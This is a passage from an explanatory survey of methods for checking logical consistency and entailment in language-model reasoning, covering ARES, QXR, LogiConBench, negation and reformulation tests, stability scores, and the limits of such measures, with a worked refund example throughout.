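- Check each step against the original premises only. Earlier mistakes can't interfere, but the judge has to redo all the intermediate reasoning at once.

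The method that You and colleagues propose, ARES, checks each step against the original premises plus whichever earlier steps have held up. Since the judge gives scores rather than verdicts, "held up" is a matter of chance:

1. Start with the original premises. (Each can have its own probability of inclusion. The main experiments used 0.95.)
2. Ask the judge to score the next step, given the claims kept so far.
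3. Keep that step with a probability equal to its score. A step that scores 0.8 survives in about four runs out of five.
4. Continue to the end of the chain, then repeat the whole process many times and average each step's scores.

In symbols, the judge is a function E(P, H) that takes premises P and a claim H and returns a number between 0 and 1. The score of step k is

τₖ = Σ Pr[α] · E(C(α), Hₖ),

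where Hₖ is the claim made at step k, α runs over every combination of earlier claims that could have been kept, C(α) is the claims in that combination, and Pr[α] is its probability. The number of combinations doubles with each claim, which is why ARES samples them.

Suppose the date on Ana's receipt is smudged and the judge gives 0.8 to "Ana bought more than 30 days ago". The model's next step is "Ana gets no refund". With Rule 1 and the previous step as premises, the judge gives this 1. Without the previous step, it gives 0.1. If every run keeps Rule 1, ARES arrives at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, while a check against all earlier claims would report 1. The doubt about the date carries over to the conclusion. (Probability theory has a bound on how doubt adds up from premises to conclusion, but ARES relies on the judge's scores instead.)

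The "guarantee" in the paper's title covers only sampling error. For a chain with m steps, N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²) runs are enough to bring every average within ε of its exact value, with probability at least 1 − δ. Ten steps with ε and δ both set to 0.1 require 265 runs. But the exact value is itself an average of the judge's scores, so if the judge gives a bad step a 1 every time, ARES will score it 1 too. The paper lists its dependence on the judge as a limitation, but its abstract still claims "certified statistical guarantees" of soundness, which is too strong.

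### Does it catch more errors?

The main experiments used two fairly weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-4B, on four datasets. PRMBench and DeltaBench are existing collections of annotated reasoning. You and your colleagues built the other two, ClaimTrees (abstract rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG") and CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps that depend on earlier steps and ingredients). In both, you removed a rule or an ingredient, which made every later step that relied on it unsound. The table gives F1 scores with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, averaged over sound and unsound steps.

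| Dataset | ARES | Against all earlier claims | Against original premises only | Whole chain at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.484 | 0.643 |
| DeltaBench | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.594 | 0.381 |
| ClaimTrees | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.619 | 0.628 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.589 | 0.530 |

ARES performs far better than the other methods on ClaimTrees. One chain uses a nonexistent rule to get from AZ to SG, then correctly applies a real rule to get from SG to C6. Checking against all earlier claims and judging the whole chain at once both gave the latter step a perfect score, while ARES gave it 0. In chains of 50 steps, ARES still scored about 0.89, compared with 0.34 for checking against all earlier claims.

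On the natural reasoning in PRMBench and DeltaBench, a simpler method does about as well as ARES. According to the paper, this is because mistakes in these datasets don't propagate much, and annotators don't always mark the resulting errors when they do. So ARES is clearly better at detecting propagated errors, which it was designed for, but it's less clear how common they are in practice. Its performance also depends heavily on the judge model. With Qwen3-4B, which tended to approve whatever step came next, ARES had the highest F1 only on ClaimTrees.

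Another test asked each method to pick the correct version of a PRMBench solution from two candidates. Using only the score of the final step, ARES picked correctly 66% of the time and no other method exceeded 31%. Random guessing would get 50%, so presumably many pairs tied. Using the average score over all steps, checking against all earlier claims picked correctly 79% of the time, and ARES 73%. ARES needs less extra computation than the formula suggests, because it can reuse the judge's answers to repeated questions and can work with fewer runs. Cutting the runs for a ten-step chain from 265 to 17 lowered F1 by less than 0.05 on every dataset.

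### Why it isn't enough to compare pairs

ARES takes the original premises as given, so it doesn't look for contradictions among them. Having a judge compare the premises two at a time is the obvious way to look, but it can miss a contradiction. In the refund example, all six pairs are consistent even though the premises as a whole are not. Even Rule 1 and Rule 2 can both be true, as long as no member bought anything more than 30 days ago. A language model might well flag those two rules anyway, since most people would expect there to be such a member eventually, but it would then be relying on an unstated premise.

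*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that sets of many sizes can be contradictory even when every smaller group of claims within them is consistent. In a simple example, three employees each work either the day or the night shift, and the claims are that Ana and Ben work different shifts, Ben and Carla work different shifts, and Carla and Ana work different shifts. Any two of these claims are compatible, but all three can't be true. The same construction works with N people and N − 1 shifts. With ten people and nine shifts, there are 45 claims, one for each pair of people. Any 44 of them are consistent because the two people in the missing claim can share a shift, so checking smaller groups of claims would never find the contradiction.

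In *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, an early study of language models as judges, Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 rate pairs of claims from 0 (inconsistent) to 10 (consistent), 100 times per pair. ChatGPT 3.5 sometimes gave 0 to "the theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated" and "the earth is flat", on the grounds that science supports one and rejects the other. That is a reason to disbelieve the second claim, but the two claims don't contradict each other. ChatGPT 4 didn't make this mistake in the spot-checked answers.

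Huntsman and colleagues also tried three claims that are contradictory only together: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. ChatGPT 4 sometimes gave the first and third a middling rating, because together they imply that the earth's sky is red. The researchers count this as a sign that the contradiction is detectable. But those two claims are consistent and should get a 10, so the lower rating probably reflects information about the real sky from the model's training. The model would have had no such information for made-up claims about an unfamiliar planet.

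To get from local ratings to a global check, they proposed using sheaves, mathematical structures that describe when local pieces of information fit together into a whole. They illustrated this with the Penrose triangle, an impossible figure whose corners each look fine but can't join up. The idea is sound, but the local pieces have to contain more than ratings. The refund statements should get six perfect scores, but so should four unrelated statements, so the scores alone can't distinguish the two sets. A method would need to record which situations each group of claims allows, then check whether all the groups allow at least one situation in common.

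### Finding the claims that conflict

QXR, the method of He and colleagues, asks the judge about whole groups instead. Its input is a contradictory set of claims, such as passages that a search system has retrieved from different documents, and its aim is to keep as many claims as possible while removing the contradictions. It repeats three steps:

1. Ask the judge whether all the remaining claims can be true together. If so, stop.
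2. If not, find a minimal inconsistent set.
3. Delete a claim from that set and go back to step 1.

The second step uses QuickXplain, an algorithm from 2004. Suppose someone mixes the four refund statements with four harmless ones about deliveries and opening hours. QuickXplain splits the eight claims in half and keeps one half as background. It then looks for the claims in the other half that are needed for the contradiction, splitting that half again until it reaches single claims. It drops "the shop closes at six" because the other claims contradict each other without it. It keeps Rule 2 because the others are consistent without it and contradictory with it. Then it searches the half that had served as background, using only the claims it kept from the first half as the new background.

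This saves many queries, because the algorithm can drop a whole group of harmless claims at once. Finding a conflict of k claims among N takes on the order of k log N queries if the judge makes no mistakes. Comparing all pairs among 30 claims takes 435 queries and might still miss the conflict. There are 27,405 ways to choose four claims from 30, so any method needs at least 15 yes-or-no answers in the worst case to identify the four that conflict.

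The third step can be more elaborate if the claims come in several groups that must each be consistent. QXR then finds one conflict per group and searches for a small set of claims that includes at least one from each conflict, since deleting a shared claim resolves several conflicts at once. In the experiments, all the claims formed one group, so each round deleted a single claim.

In the refund example, QXR would find all four statements and then delete one by a fixed tie-breaking rule. Whether Ana gets her money back depends on which one it deletes. He et al. suggest giving each claim a deletion cost so that less reliable claims are deleted first, but they haven't tested this. They also warn that deleting claims may suppress a correct minority view.

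The baseline for QXR was asking the same model once for the largest consistent subset. Sets of roughly 30 claims with known contradictions were drawn from VitaminC and FEVER, which are fact-checking datasets. RAMDocs contains conflicting search results. In the table, F1 measures how closely the claims each method kept match the valid ones.

| Judge | Dataset | Valid claims kept, asked once | Valid claims kept, QXR | F1, asked once | F1, QXR |
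|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | VitaminC | 57.4% | 96.8% | 0.611 | 0.976 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | FEVER | 98.4% | 95.8% | 0.989 | 0.964 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | VitaminC | 61.7% | 95.7% | 0.762 | 0.966 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | FEVER | 90.1% | 94.7% | 0.944 | 0.962 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | RAMDocs | 81.4% | 85.4% | 0.882 | 0.870 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | RAMDocs | 82.2% | 95.2% | 0.861 | 0.904 |

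Across seven judges on VitaminC and FEVER, QXR had a higher F1 than asking once in 13 of 14 comparisons. Models asked only once usually noticed that something was wrong but threw out too much. The exception to QXR's higher F1 was Opus 4.6 on FEVER, yet the same model was the worst of the seven on VitaminC when asked once. He et al. suggest that VitaminC's contradictions are subtler, but weaker models coped with them, so my guess is that the prompt or the answer format was the problem.

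These results support QXR as a way to avoid deleting too much. They are weaker evidence that QXR finds contradictions pairwise checks would miss. In VitaminC, every planted contradiction is between two claims, so a good pairwise checker could find them all. The paper leaves out exhaustive pairwise comparison as a baseline because it requires too many comparisons. A dataset of four-statement conflicts like Ana's would be a better test.

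The judge's mistakes can also make QXR fail. If the judge wrongly calls the full set consistent, QXR stops at once and leaves the contradiction in. Real judges can also call a set consistent after calling part of it contradictory. Those two verdicts can't both be right, and QuickXplain assumes this won't happen. In the experiments, the judge was asked each question once and gave a plain yes or no. The paper proposes using a score instead, and asking again or abstaining when the score is close to the threshold, but reports no results for this.

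### How reliable are the judges?

*LogiConBench*, a benchmark submitted to the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, tests models on artificial sets of two to five statements. A program generates logical formulas, works out which combinations of true and false are possible, and turns the formulas into English with templates and random words. There are three tasks:

- Given a label of true or false for each statement, decide whether the labels contradict each other.
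- List every combination of labels that is consistent. For "Ana is a member" and "Ana is a member and bought 45 days ago", three of the four combinations are possible. The second statement can't be true while the first is false.
- Given some consistent premises, write new statements that are consistent with them.

The 14 models included GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, along with older or smaller ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. All date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher.

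The first task is the closest to what an entailment judge does. The best models got 85–95% right, but the averages hide large biases. With five statements and no worked examples, some of the results were:

| Model | Consistent labels recognized | Contradictory labels recognized |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 96.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 74.9% | 96.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.1% | 93.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 95.1% | 2.4% |

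On *LogiConBench*, Claude 3.5 Haiku called almost everything consistent, so it would miss nearly every contradiction as a judge. Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite bias and would raise many false alarms. Yet as QXR's judge on VitaminC, Sonnet 4 reached an F1 of 0.960. VitaminC's contradictions are between plain factual claims, while *LogiConBench* uses complex combinations of "and", "or" and "not". A judge's accuracy on one kind of text evidently doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another.

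The second task was much harder. GPT-5 did best, producing exactly the right list 34% of the time, averaged over the four sizes, after seeing three examples with their reasoning. With five statements, it was right only 15.5% of the time. This score understates its ability to judge entailment, because five statements have 32 possible combinations and a single omission makes the whole answer wrong. With partial credit, GPT-5's F1 was about 0.79. The paper reports that models often left out combinations, repeated them or used the wrong format, which are failures of systematic search as much as of logic.

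The other models' scores on this task warrant some caution. With two statements, Grok 4 Fast gave a usable answer in 13.3% of cases but was exactly right in 20.4%, which is impossible unless the two percentages refer to different sets of answers.

On the third task, the best models wrote consistent statements about 83% of the time with two groups of facts and about 43% of the time with five. Rewriting the second task's template sentences in more natural English barely changed the performance of the large models but worsened that of the small ones.

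### Errors that people also make

A model judge's mistakes do more damage if the people who read its verdicts tend to make the same ones. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, tested 38 models on 383 problems chosen to lead people into errors. They asked the models what, if anything, follows from some premises, rather than using them as judges. The problems came from the erotetic theory of reasoning, a psychological theory that holds that people treat premises as questions and drop possible answers too early.

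One of the theory's standard examples has two premises. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. In an unpublished study that the paper cites, 60% of people said it follows that Mary has an ace. It doesn't, because John might have a queen and someone else a jack, while Sally also has a king. But Sally's king matches the first alternative, so people forget the second.

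Richardson and colleagues used a program to generate problems of this kind, set in unfamiliar places such as an alchemist's laboratory. A small model translated the answers into formulas, and a solver checked whether they followed from the premises. On average, 40.6% of a model's answers were correct. Among the wrong answers, the share that matched the predicted human fallacy rose with the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences (ρ = 0.360, p = 0.0265).

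Fallacies as a share of all answers had no significant relationship with a model's strength, although parts of the paper say that better models commit more of them. Accuracy had no significant relationship with strength either. But when a stronger model was wrong, it was more likely to be wrong in the way a person would be. That correlation is modest, and the 38 models aren't really independent data points because several come from the same families.

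The newest models in the study were from the generation of GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the reasoning models could use only 2,400 tokens (word fragments) of thinking per problem. The finding of no link between strength and accuracy may well not hold for later models with a larger thinking limit. The most recent judges described in this section are Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which He and colleagues tested on conflicting factual claims rather than on problems like these.

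Richardson and colleagues also reversed the order of the premises, which can't affect what follows from them. Depending on the model, this turned between 20% and 88% of the fallacious answers into correct ones. Some of those answers might have changed anyway if the researchers had asked again in the same order, so the reversal probably doesn't account for the whole effect. Still, the result suggests a simple precaution for anyone who uses an entailment judge, which is to shuffle the premises, ask again, and distrust any verdict that changes.

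## Does a model contradict itself when a question is asked in another form?

A tester can find wrong answers without an answer key or formulas by asking a question again in a form that must either keep the answer the same or change it in a known way. Shuffling the premises, for example, should not change the answer. Asking whether Ana gets a refund, and then whether it's false that she gets one, should produce opposite answers. If both answers are yes, at least one is wrong.

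Such a test gives a minimum for the number of errors a model makes. If a model answers 100 questions and their negations, and contradicts itself on 20 of the pairs, at least 20 of its 200 answers are wrong. The test doesn't show which answer in each of those pairs is wrong, and it misses every pair in which the model gets both questions wrong.

### Negation, implication and transitivity

Most of these tests rely on one of three rules:

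- Negation consistency: a model gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Answering yes to both "Ana gets a refund" and "Ana doesn't get a refund" breaks the rule, and so does answering no to both.
- Implication consistency: if A entails B, a model that accepts A also accepts B. A model breaks this rule if it agrees that Ana bought 45 days ago but denies that she bought more than 30 days ago.
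- Transitivity consistency: a model that accepts two links of a chain also accepts the link from one end to the other. If it agrees that every gold member is a member and that every member gets a refund, it can't deny that every gold member gets a refund.

The negation rule needs adjusting when the tester asks whether a statement follows from some premises instead of whether it is true. Without Fact 1, the refund premises don't entail that Ana's order shipped from Lisbon or that it didn't, so the correct answer to "Does it follow?" is no for both statements. Answering yes to both is still an error unless the premises contradict each other, in which case both statements follow in classical logic.

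A fair test of transitivity must also use links that have no exceptions, such as "every gold member is a member". Everyday "if" statements allow exceptions, so a model could reasonably violate transitivity with them, as in the soaked match example.

### Using contradictions to correct answers

Some of the early work on these rules tried to repair a model's answers as well as test them. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stored a model's yes-or-no answers about plants and animals, along with rules connecting them. A solver then changed some answers to reduce the number of broken rules, while trying to keep the answers the model was most confident about. The system could also include relevant stored answers with the next question.

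ConCoRD, a system by Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), used an entailment classifier instead of rules that somebody had to supply. The model proposes several answers to each question, the classifier estimates which answers support or contradict each other, and a solver picks the best combination of answers.

Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, had the model generate the related statements too. They had noticed that GPT-3 answered "true" both when told that one comes before zero and when told that one comes after zero. Their method, named after Socrates' style of questioning, works as follows:

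1. Ask the model to explain why a statement is true and, separately, why it is false.
2. Ask whether each explanation is true, and whether its negation is true. If the answers are opposite, the explanation passes.
3. If an explanation fails, ask the model to explain that explanation in the same two ways. Drop any branch that never reaches a statement that passes.
4. Have a solver choose truth values for everything that remains, including the original statement.

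For example, the model might say that Captain Kirk isn't part of *Star Wars* because he is a character in *Star Trek*. This gives the solver two constraints. The explanation is true, and if it is true, the original statement is false. The first constraint has the weight

w = (p(E) − p(¬E)) / (p(E) + p(¬E)),

where p(E) is the probability that the model calls explanation E true and p(¬E) is the same for its negation. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a weight of 0.8, while 0.9 and 0.4 give only 0.38. The solver looks for the truth values that satisfy the greatest total weight. In the main experiments, an entailment classifier decided which statements supported or contradicted each other.

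With this method, GPT-3 answered 72.5%, 69.5% and 85.2% of the questions correctly on the development sets of three true-or-false benchmarks. Taking the majority answer from several sampled lines of reasoning gave 61.4%, 60.8% and 70.5%. So the contradictions helped identify wrong answers, at least for a model from that period. But the solver keeps the claims that the model's outputs support most strongly, so it won't correct an error that the model makes consistently.

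*Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, ICLR 2025) extended the tests to "and" and "or". If a model accepts A and rejects B, it should reject "A and B" and accept "A or B". Models were often inconsistent, especially on more complex combinations. The rule for "or" also means that a model rejecting both A and B should reject "A or B". Like the negation rule, this holds for truth but not for entailment. If the date on Ana's receipt is smudged, the premises still entail that she either did or didn't buy more than 30 days ago, but they don't entail either one. A tester who applied the rule to questions about entailment would count three correct answers as a contradiction.

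### The same question in five forms

A more recent benchmark separates the effects of different changes in wording. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 families of five questions. In one family, the original question states that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The other four versions:

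- replace the rule with its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining"
- ask whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet
- ask whether the ground is not wet, which reverses the answer
- ask in the passive whether the ground is "made wet"

Models could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". A family counted as consistent only if the model got all five versions right. Unlike the tests above, this one therefore uses an answer key, and a model that gave the same wrong answer to five equivalent questions would count as inconsistent. The runs date from April 2026.

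| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Some gap between the columns is inevitable, because getting five questions right is harder than getting one right. If GPT-5.4-mini had an independent 98.9% chance of answering each version correctly, it would get all five right about 95% of the time. Its actual rate was 60.3%, so the rewording must have made the questions harder. It got both the original and the reworded question right in 98.7% of families when the rewording was in the passive, 84.6% when it used double negation and 72.4% when it was the contrapositive.

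The label "contrapositive" covers more than one kind of change, though. In the family about whether cats are mammals, the "contrapositive" version asks whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be wrong. That isn't a contrapositive in the usual sense, so the 72.4% figure doesn't cover only contrapositives.

GPT-5.4 got exactly the same overall score with and without reasoning, but its results by category were very different:

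| Category | No reasoning | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic ("if", "and", "or", "not") | 86% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| De Morgan's laws (negating "and" and "or") | 100% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("every", "some") | 92% | 20% |
| Inferences with several steps | 100% | 100% |
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |

With reasoning off and no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 was consistent on only half of the nested-negation families. These contain questions such as whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals. Turning reasoning on removed nearly all of these inconsistencies. Telling the model to think step by step while reasoning was off did not change its overall score.

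The sharp drop on quantifier questions came from excessive caution. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions, and Gu and Chen counted all 119 as wrong. It gave that answer to 24 of the 50 original questions and 38 of the 50 double negations. In most of the affected families, it gave definite answers to some versions but not to others. This is a contradiction if "cannot be determined" means that the premises don't settle the question, but not if it means that the model couldn't work out the answer.

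Models also mishandle negation outside logic puzzles. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, tested 16 models on 14 ethical scenarios, some worded to say that a person should not do something. Open-source models endorsed the prohibited action 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation. Commercial models did better, but their answers still shifted with the wording.

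### Stability as a measure of entailment

The tests so far change a question's wording or logical form. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) instead put an irrelevant sentence before an unchanged question. For instance, before asking what EP Rosalía released in 2019, they add that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They treat a stable answer as a sign that the prompt and the model's knowledge together entail the response.

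They get there by treating a model as a mixture of possible worlds, each with a probability. In each world, every statement is either true or false. The probability that prompt f entails response g is

P(f ⊨ g) = 1 − Σ P(v),

where the sum covers every world v in which f is true and g is false. If there are no such worlds, the probability is 1, which agrees with the ordinary definition of entailment.

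The formula gives the probability that f is false or g is true, so, oddly, an improbable prompt entails any response with high probability. If there is a 10% chance that Ana is a member, then "Ana is a member" entails "the order shipped from Lisbon" with a probability of at least 0.9. A contradictory prompt is true in no world, so it entails every response with probability 1, which is a probabilistic form of explosion.

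Wu and colleagues compare two sets of answers instead of calculating this probability, because they have no direct way to list the worlds or their probabilities. They collect 30 answers to the original prompt and 30 to versions with added sentences, then measure how far apart the two sets are. Their score, C3, is 1 minus that distance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then checked, across 16 models and six benchmarks, whether C3 was higher for correct answers. The table gives the AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. The comparison method, self-consistency, scores an answer by how often the model repeats it when asked the unchanged question several times.

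| Benchmark | C3 | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 |
| FActScore (facts in long answers) | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 |

C3 did better on all six, though often only slightly. Its largest advantage was on SimpleQA, where the average gap between score and actual accuracy fell from 0.393 to 0.166. So adding irrelevant sentences seems to expose some weak answers that repeating the question doesn't.

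This is evidence that stability goes with correctness, but it doesn't show that stability measures entailment. A model that answers that Ana's order shipped from Lisbon, whatever the surrounding text, would get a perfect score even though nothing in the premises supports that answer. Wu and colleagues found clusters of questions on which models were stable and wrong. C3 also gives a score of 1 to a model that picks between two answers at random, as long as the proportions are the same with and without the added sentence, because the distance is then zero.

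### Passing by committing to nothing

Besides answering at random, a model can do well without reasoning by answering "no" whenever it is asked whether a statement follows, since it will then never say that both a statement and its negation follow. Implication tests have the same weakness, because a model that denies that Ana is a member can't violate a rule about members by what it says about her. These good scores are vacuous passes, which a model gets because it commits to nothing or because the premises contradict each other.

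Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, tried to measure how much this matters. They gave models the premises and asked whether a claim A follows, then asked separately whether its negation follows. From the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no", they calculated p(A) and p(¬A), the probability of a "yes" to each question, and two scores:

- violation = max(0, p(A) + p(¬A) − 1)
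- commitment = p(A) + p(¬A)

A model that assigns 0.9 to the claim and 0.8 to its negation has a commitment of 1.7 and a violation of 0.7. A model that assigns 0.05 to both has a commitment of 0.1 and no violation. The violation is zero whenever the two numbers add up to 1 or less, however badly the model reasons.

They also converted the two numbers into a verdict, which is "true" if p(A) is at least 0.6 and exceeds p(¬A) by at least 0.1, "false" if the reverse holds, and "uncertain" otherwise. Coverage is the share of examples with a verdict of true or false. The main experiment tested four models of about 1 to 3 billion parameters on 204 examples from FOLIO, the dataset of short stories with expert-written formulas. During peer review, Mohammad and Hasan added two Llama models, the larger with 8 billion parameters.

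| Model | Mean violation | Mean commitment | Coverage | Accuracy, all examples | Accuracy when committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.025 | 0.115 | 7.4% | 38.2% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.131 | 0.529 | 39.6% | 34.4% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.166 | 0.674 | 30.9% | 40.2% | 50.8% |
| Phi-2 | 0.195 | 1.164 | 41.7% | 44.1% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.284 | 0.841 | 56.9% | 35.8% | 49.1% |
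| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.698 | 1.698 | 79.4% | 34.3% | 34.6% |

Qwen2.5-3B scored by far the best on violations, but it gave a definite verdict on only about 15 of the 204 examples. It withheld a verdict about as often when the premises settled the question as when they didn't. TinyLlama, by contrast, leaned towards "yes" for both the claim and its negation on every example.

None of these models could really do the task. The right answer was "true" for 80 examples, "false" for 62 and "uncertain" for 62, so always answering "true" would have scored 39.2%, and only two of the six models beat that. The results show that a very weak model can get a very good consistency score, but they provide little evidence about how often strong models do.

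*Coherence Under Commitment* describes a "sharp" trade-off between commitment and consistency, but part of this trade-off follows from arithmetic, because violation equals commitment minus 1 whenever commitment exceeds 1. A good reasoner faces no trade-off. If a claim follows from consistent premises, the reasoner should give 1 to the claim and 0 to its negation, which results in full commitment and no violation.

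The paper's ideal of a commitment of 1 on every example is also wrong for its questions. When the premises leave a claim undetermined, neither the claim nor its negation follows, so both probabilities should be near 0. On these 204 examples, a perfect model would have a mean commitment of about 0.70 and a coverage of about 70%. A model that gave 0.5 to everything would match the paper's ideal exactly, with no violations and a commitment of 1. Its coverage would be zero, however, so coverage is probably the more useful safeguard.

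Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. Qwen2.5-3B has violations on 6.4% of examples and a mean violation of 0.025 over all examples, so its violations must average about 0.39, but the paper lists its largest as 0.245. The paper also reports a rank correlation of 0.97 between the four main models' positions on FOLIO and on a second dataset. With four models and no ties, the correlation can't fall between 0.8 and 1. These problems don't affect the point about vacuous passes, which follows from the formulas, but the exact numbers may be unreliable.

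Mohammad and Hasan also suggest that models may learn to hedge as they get larger. Coverage fell from 30.9% to 7.4% between the smaller and larger Qwen models, and from 56.9% to 39.6% between the two Llamas, with little change in accuracy. Two pairs of small models are weak evidence for a trend, but GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "cannot be determined" 119 times, which shows that a much stronger model can also hedge too much. Gu and Chen could identify these errors because they had an answer key. A test that counted only cases where a model accepted both a claim and its negation would have missed all 119.

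### Do the tests measure beliefs or only answers?

Contradictory answers don't necessarily show that a model has contradictory beliefs, since they may come from unstable information about the world or from misreading one of the questions. The answers alone are often not enough to tell which. For example, when GPT-5.4 made mistakes on nested negations about cats being mammals, it presumably had the right information about cats and more likely lost track of the negations, as people do.

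A base model has learned only to continue text, without further training to follow instructions, so it is questionable whether its output should be called an answer. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that we cannot assume its output is an attempt to answer correctly. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a wrong answer can be a good continuation.

Two prompts illustrate this. One says that if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner, adds that Ann had lunch, and ends with "Therefore,". The other has the same rule but adds that Sam made dinner. "Sam made dinner" is a valid conclusion to the first prompt, but "Ann had lunch" is an invalid conclusion to the second, since Sam might have made dinner even if Ann had no lunch. A model can produce both conclusions with one simple pattern, by copying the name that has appeared only once and the words that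 followed it. Across 7,600 pairs of prompts, most of the 13 base models tested usually completed both kinds this way.

A consistency test could easily count one case as valid reasoning and the other as a fallacy, although the same copying habit would explain both. This objection doesn't apply to models trained to follow instructions, and Chan and colleagues accept that testers may judge those models by whether their answers are correct. It does affect one result above, because Phi-2, the most accurate model in *Coherence Under Commitment*, is a base model.

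Logical tests can also miss conflicts between what a model asserts and what it claims to believe. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, even though both halves could be true. A solver would find the sentence consistent. If a model output "Ana gets a refund" and then "I don't believe Ana gets a refund", it would pass every test in this section.

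Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models recognize this absurdity. The models read sentences by a speaker named Robin and judged whether they made sense. Overall, they accepted sentences like Moore's less often than ordinary ones but more often than plain contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. When Robin was just reading a line aloud from a worksheet before adding that she didn't believe it, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. The same change raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by 6 points with reasoning and 15 without.

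Zheng and colleagues then asked both what Robin would say in a given situation and what situation she must be in if she said a given sentence. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes it isn't. Most models indicated that she wouldn't say "the walkway is safe, but I don't believe it" in this situation, but many of them named the same situation as a possible explanation when given that sentence. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. The models' written reasoning often mentioned Moore, so they may have been recalling a known puzzle instead of working out what Robin thinks.

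But the mismatch isn't clearly a contradiction, because Robin might rarely say this on the walkway and still be more likely to say it there than anywhere else. The researchers had to convert ratings from 0 to 10 into "possible" and "impossible", which hides this distinction. The questions were also about Robin's beliefs, not the model's, so the study doesn't settle whether a model's answers express beliefs. It does show that models can judge individual sentences much as people do without applying one consistent account of the speaker.

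In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, De Langis, Öncel and colleagues gave models pairs of stories, one coherent and one containing an event that didn't fit. They could reliably identify the incoherent events from the models' internal activations, but this signal had disappeared by the end of the story. When they asked the models to rate the whole story, the ratings separated the two versions poorly. A model can apparently detect a contradiction while processing a story and still fail to report it when asked.

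## What do degrees of truth measure?

The shop either owes Ana a refund or it doesn't, but a chatbot's reply to her can be short or polite to different degrees. A tester who wants a plain true or false has to pick a cutoff, such as 50 words, and then a reply of 51 words fails just as a reply of 500 does. Fuzzy logic lets the tester give each statement a degree of truth instead, and it has rules for calculating the degree of a compound statement from the degrees of its parts.

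The degrees of the simple statements have to come from somewhere else. For "short", a tester might give 1 to replies of up to 50 words and 0 to replies of 100 words or more, with the degree falling linearly in between, so that a 70-word reply is short to degree 0.6. A function that turns a measurement into a degree of truth in this way is called a membership function. For "polite", the tester would probably ask people or a language model for a rating. No rule for combining degrees can correct poor ratings.

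### Three sets of rules

Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), in *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, survey systems that combine logic with machine learning, and list the three best-known sets of rules. Two of them have the names of the logicians Kurt Gödel and Jan Łukasiewicz. Here x and y are the degrees of A and B:

| Statement | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
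|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | the smaller of x and y | xy | x + y − 1, but never below 0 |
| A or B | the larger of x and y | x + y − xy | x + y, but never above 1 |
| Not A | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| If A then B, when x is greater than y | y | y/x | 1 − x + y |

When B's degree of truth, y, is at least as large as A's, x, "if A then B" has degree 1 under all three. If every degree is 0 or 1, all the rules agree with classical logic.

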